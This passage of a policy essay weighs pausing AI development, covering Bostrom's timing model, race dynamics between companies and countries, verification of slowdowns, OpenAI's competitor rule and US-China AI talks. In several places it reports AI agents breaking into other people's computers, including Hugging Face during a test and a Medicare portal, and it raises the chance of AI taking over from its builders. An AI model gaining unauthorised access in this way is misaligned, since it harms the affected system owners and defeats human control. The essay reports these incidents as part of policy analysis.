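| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace. People gain little by waiting if research makes hardly any progress, and they don't have to wait long if it progresses very fast.

Bostrom then lets the rate of progress vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have built a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until that point and then pausing before wide release, often for months or a few years.

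### What the timing model leaves out

A 19% chance of killing everyone is a much looser standard of "safe enough" than the one-in-ten-million limits that other writers discuss. Part of the difference comes from the model's assumption that 2.5% of people die every year, starting now. But 62 million deaths a year is less than 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive today are decades from death. With that lower rate, and safety improving by 10% a year, the formula implies that people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the correction matters most for short waits, which are the kind Bostrom usually recommends.

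He also counts only people who are alive now. He notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely and if future generations also counted. In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that working out the best timing overall would require considering other important factors.

People alive today also have different interests. By the same formula, with safety improving by 10% a year, somebody with five years left should accept a 65% risk of disaster, while somebody with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. A heart patient can decide about his own operation, but superintelligence would arrive on the same date for everyone. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier date, since the old and sick have the least time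 to wait. But an earlier date would also expose healthy children to a risk they have good reason to refuse.

### Whether people would restart a stopped technology

Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end. Suppose a short pause would cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 5%. On his assumptions, and ignoring deaths during the pause, going ahead now gives people 1,260 years of life on average (0.9 × 1,400), and going ahead after the pause gives them 1,330 (0.95 × 1,400). If the pause becomes a permanent ban, they get 40. The pause is a mistake if the chance of a permanent ban is above about 5% (70 ÷ 1,290).

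Katja Grace, who thinks too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, sees little risk of this. Nuclear power, one of Thierer's examples of excessive regulation, partly supports her view, because engineers still know how to build reactors. But it also shows that regulation can hold a technology back for decades.

Grace's argument works better for future generations than for people alive today. If a ban lasted 60 years, humanity could still enjoy nearly all the later benefits, but most of today's adults would be dead. Someone who cares mainly about living people can therefore agree with her that development would restart and still think a long stop would be a disaster.

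Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless one dominant country or an international body controlled the timing. This makes it awkward to argue both that a pause is pointless because rivals will never stop and that it is dangerous because it would last forever. A worldwide ban strict enough to stop everybody is more likely to become permanent than a weak pause, which may fail because somebody ignores it.

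### The fear that a rival will get there first

People who make the rivalry argument fear what would happen if a hostile country had the most powerful AI. In 2023, a writer in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market think tank the Manhattan Institute, asked, "Who gets there first—us, or our rivals?" The writer thought that no international body could persuade every government to pause, and that humanity would be far less safe if safety concerns made America lose the race.

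Kriti Upadhyaya (2026), in *AI*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, writes that people cannot and should not try to stop AI development, "especially in an environment where our adversaries will not slow down". But she also wants the United States and India to agree on capability thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny and strict testing, and she wants governments to act while they still can.

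President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he said that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep that lead, and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Whether a country loses its lead by slowing down depends on how far ahead it is and how long the slowdown lasts. If the United States is six months ahead and develops AI at half speed for six months, it makes three months' progress while China makes six, so the American lead shrinks to three months. Leading Chinese open-weight models were still several months behind on hacking tasks in July, so pauses of a few weeks, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, would use up only part of the lead.

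This calculation could soon become less favourable. Rodriguez points out that if a rival's AI systems do all its research, the rival could make progress during the leader's one-month pause that would previously have taken several months. The leader would then have much less time for precautions.

The rivalry argument also assumes that whoever builds powerful AI first will control it. If so, it matters a great deal whether the winner is a democracy. But if the AI takes over from its builders, neither country wins. People who fear a Chinese victory and think a loss of control is unlikely therefore have a good reason to keep going. That reason is much weaker for people who think a loss of control is the main danger, because an American lead could just mean that the disaster starts in the United States.

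### Why two companies may race against their wishes

Companies face a similar problem. Rodriguez says a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all agree that slower development would be safer. Anthropic cited a related worry when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

A game with two companies, A and B, shows how this can happen. All the numbers are hypothetical. The market is worth 10 points. The companies get 5 each if they both slow down or both race, but if only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Racing is dangerous, so each company that races reduces both companies' expected scores by 2 points each.

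| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 5 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

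The result depends on how dangerous racing is. A company that races gains 3 points of the market and adds 2 points of expected loss. If the added loss were 4, both companies would slow down without any agreement. Companies may therefore race partly because they underestimate the danger, or because they expect most of the harm to fall on other people. A law that made them pay for the harm could make slowing down the better choice even if the danger stayed the same.

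People who say that one company's pause changes little usually assume a different game, in which the first company to race creates most of the danger. Suppose the first racer causes an expected loss of 4 points for both companies, and a second racer adds only 1.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

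A should now race if B races, because slowing down alone would lose it customers and remove little of the danger. But if B slows down, A does better by slowing down as well. A lone pause can therefore be pointless even when a joint pause is in both companies' interests. To pause together, each company needs good evidence about what the other is doing. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, similarly told TechRadar that a slowdown by countries works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

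### What verification changes

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise isn't enough, because each company gains by breaking it. Suppose they agree to slow down and allow inspections. If inspectors catch A racing, B starts racing immediately and both companies get 1 point. If v is the chance that the inspectors catch A in time, cheating gives A an average of:

6 × (1 − v) + 1 × v = 6 − 5v

A gets 5 points for keeping the agreement, so cheating leaves it worse off on average if v, the chance of being caught, is above 20%. If a secret racer could win the whole market, it would get 8 points when nobody caught it (10 − 2), and v would have to be above 43% to make cheating the worse choice. Inspections don't have to be perfect to discourage cheating, but they have to catch it more often when the prize is larger.

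Inspections also have to work quickly. If A can gain a permanent lead before inspectors discover anything, B's threat to start racing won't deter it. And inspections that deter a company that thinks like A may not deter a reckless one, or a government that values victory far more than money.

Bostrom suggests a limited agreement if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. He warns that some parties might cheat by moving the work into secret programmes, and that accusations of cheating could start a conflict. The inspections would also miss progress made without large training runs, such as more efficient methods.

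A single company that is ahead could also use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is only a few months.

### OpenAI's rule about careless competitors

The rule that lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without them partly anticipates this problem. OpenAI sets four conditions for using it:

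1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably than its competitor's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the rule when OpenAI introduced it. Rodriguez paraphrases the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out the four conditions.

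The conditions do restrict OpenAI. A rival must release something to trigger the rule, so secret research isn't enough, and the public announcement would give critics a chance to object. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the third is easier to meet when a rival has already done most of the damage. Suppose a rival's unprotected model causes $1 billion of harm a year, and a similar release by OpenAI would add $30 million. OpenAI could reasonably call this a small change in the overall risk, though it might not have accepted the same $30 million of harm if its rival had been careful.

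The rule is sensible in the second game because rivals can expect OpenAI to keep its safeguards as long as they keep theirs. A company that knows it can respond to a careless rival may also be more willing to promise safeguards. The rule does less good in the prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by being the careless one.

The rule is also fragile when there are many companies, because one careless release is enough to trigger it. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one will is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Companies other than OpenAI also compare themselves with rivals. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six companies' frameworks indicate that they consider their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which could lead them to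 lower their own safeguards.

The pauses of 2026 show that companies don't always behave as they do in the first game. But OpenAI paused only after its own agents had broken into other people's computers, and the pauses were short. The pauses are good evidence that a company will accept a small loss after a scare, but weak evidence that it would stop alone for a year.

Rodriguez concludes that somebody has to set rules that bind every company at once. An American law could do this for American companies and remove much of their reason to race each other, but it would not bind Chinese companies, so the rivalry between the two countries would remain.

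### Slowing the release instead of the research

Some people hope to avoid the problem by slowing release rather than development. A column in Observer argues that investment and research should continue, but that companies should test new models thoroughly before releasing them widely. It compares AI companies to pharmaceutical laboratories, which develop many dangerous compounds but cannot sell a drug until it has passed safety tests.

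| | Slower release | Slower development |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits people lose** | They wait for a model that already exists | They keep today's models but wait for better ones |
| **Effect on a rival** | It may win customers, but the company keeps its research lead | It may catch up in research as well |
| **Dangers during the delay** | Theft of the new model, or accidents inside the company | Theft or misuse of existing models |

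Slower release fits Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause before wide use. It also answers much of the rivalry argument, because a country can keep its technical lead while its companies test their models. It protects the public against misuse by customers, which is the danger many biology and hacking thresholds are meant to address.

The comparison with drugs fails if the product can do harm before it goes on sale. An experimental drug can't leave the laboratory on its own, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one. An unreleased model can also speed up research on its successor. Slower release therefore works only if the company can contain its models and limit its own use of them. Until OpenAI and other companies can do both reliably, the case for building quickly and pausing later is weaker than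 Bostrom's slogan suggests.

### China's response and the talks with Washington

TechRadar reports that the Chinese government dismissed the American companies' calls to slow down as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The Observer column describes a Chinese concern that American AI leaders were coordinating to stop China catching up.

A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Amodei wanted a pause that would keep America ahead. His September essay, which began the latest round of appeals, warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and he has also proposed restricting the transfer of advanced chips to China. Trump's promise to stay ahead gave China little reason to expect America to slow down. Each country's statements made it easier for people in the other to argue that restraint would be one-sided.

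But the Chinese government had already agreed to talk about AI's dangers. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed them in Beijing in May and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September as part of trade talks. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

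The governments also have to set a threshold for which incidents are serious enough to report through the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that both countries would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents.

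In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the AI dialogue between the US and China was under way and that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing these practices would be useful even if neither country slowed down, because a better test in one country can prevent an accident that harms the other.

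Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump said the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation of it (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). The governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to the same article. On 20 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

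None of these announcements limits how fast either country develops AI or gives inspectors access to either country's data centres. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Disputes over chips continue, though Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

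An incident channel cannot verify a slowdown, but it could make each government want one. In the first game, companies stop racing once the expected loss from racing exceeds the 3 points they gain by it. If the two governments shared honest accident reports and concluded that the danger was that large, each would have its own reason to slow down, even if it still distrusted the other.
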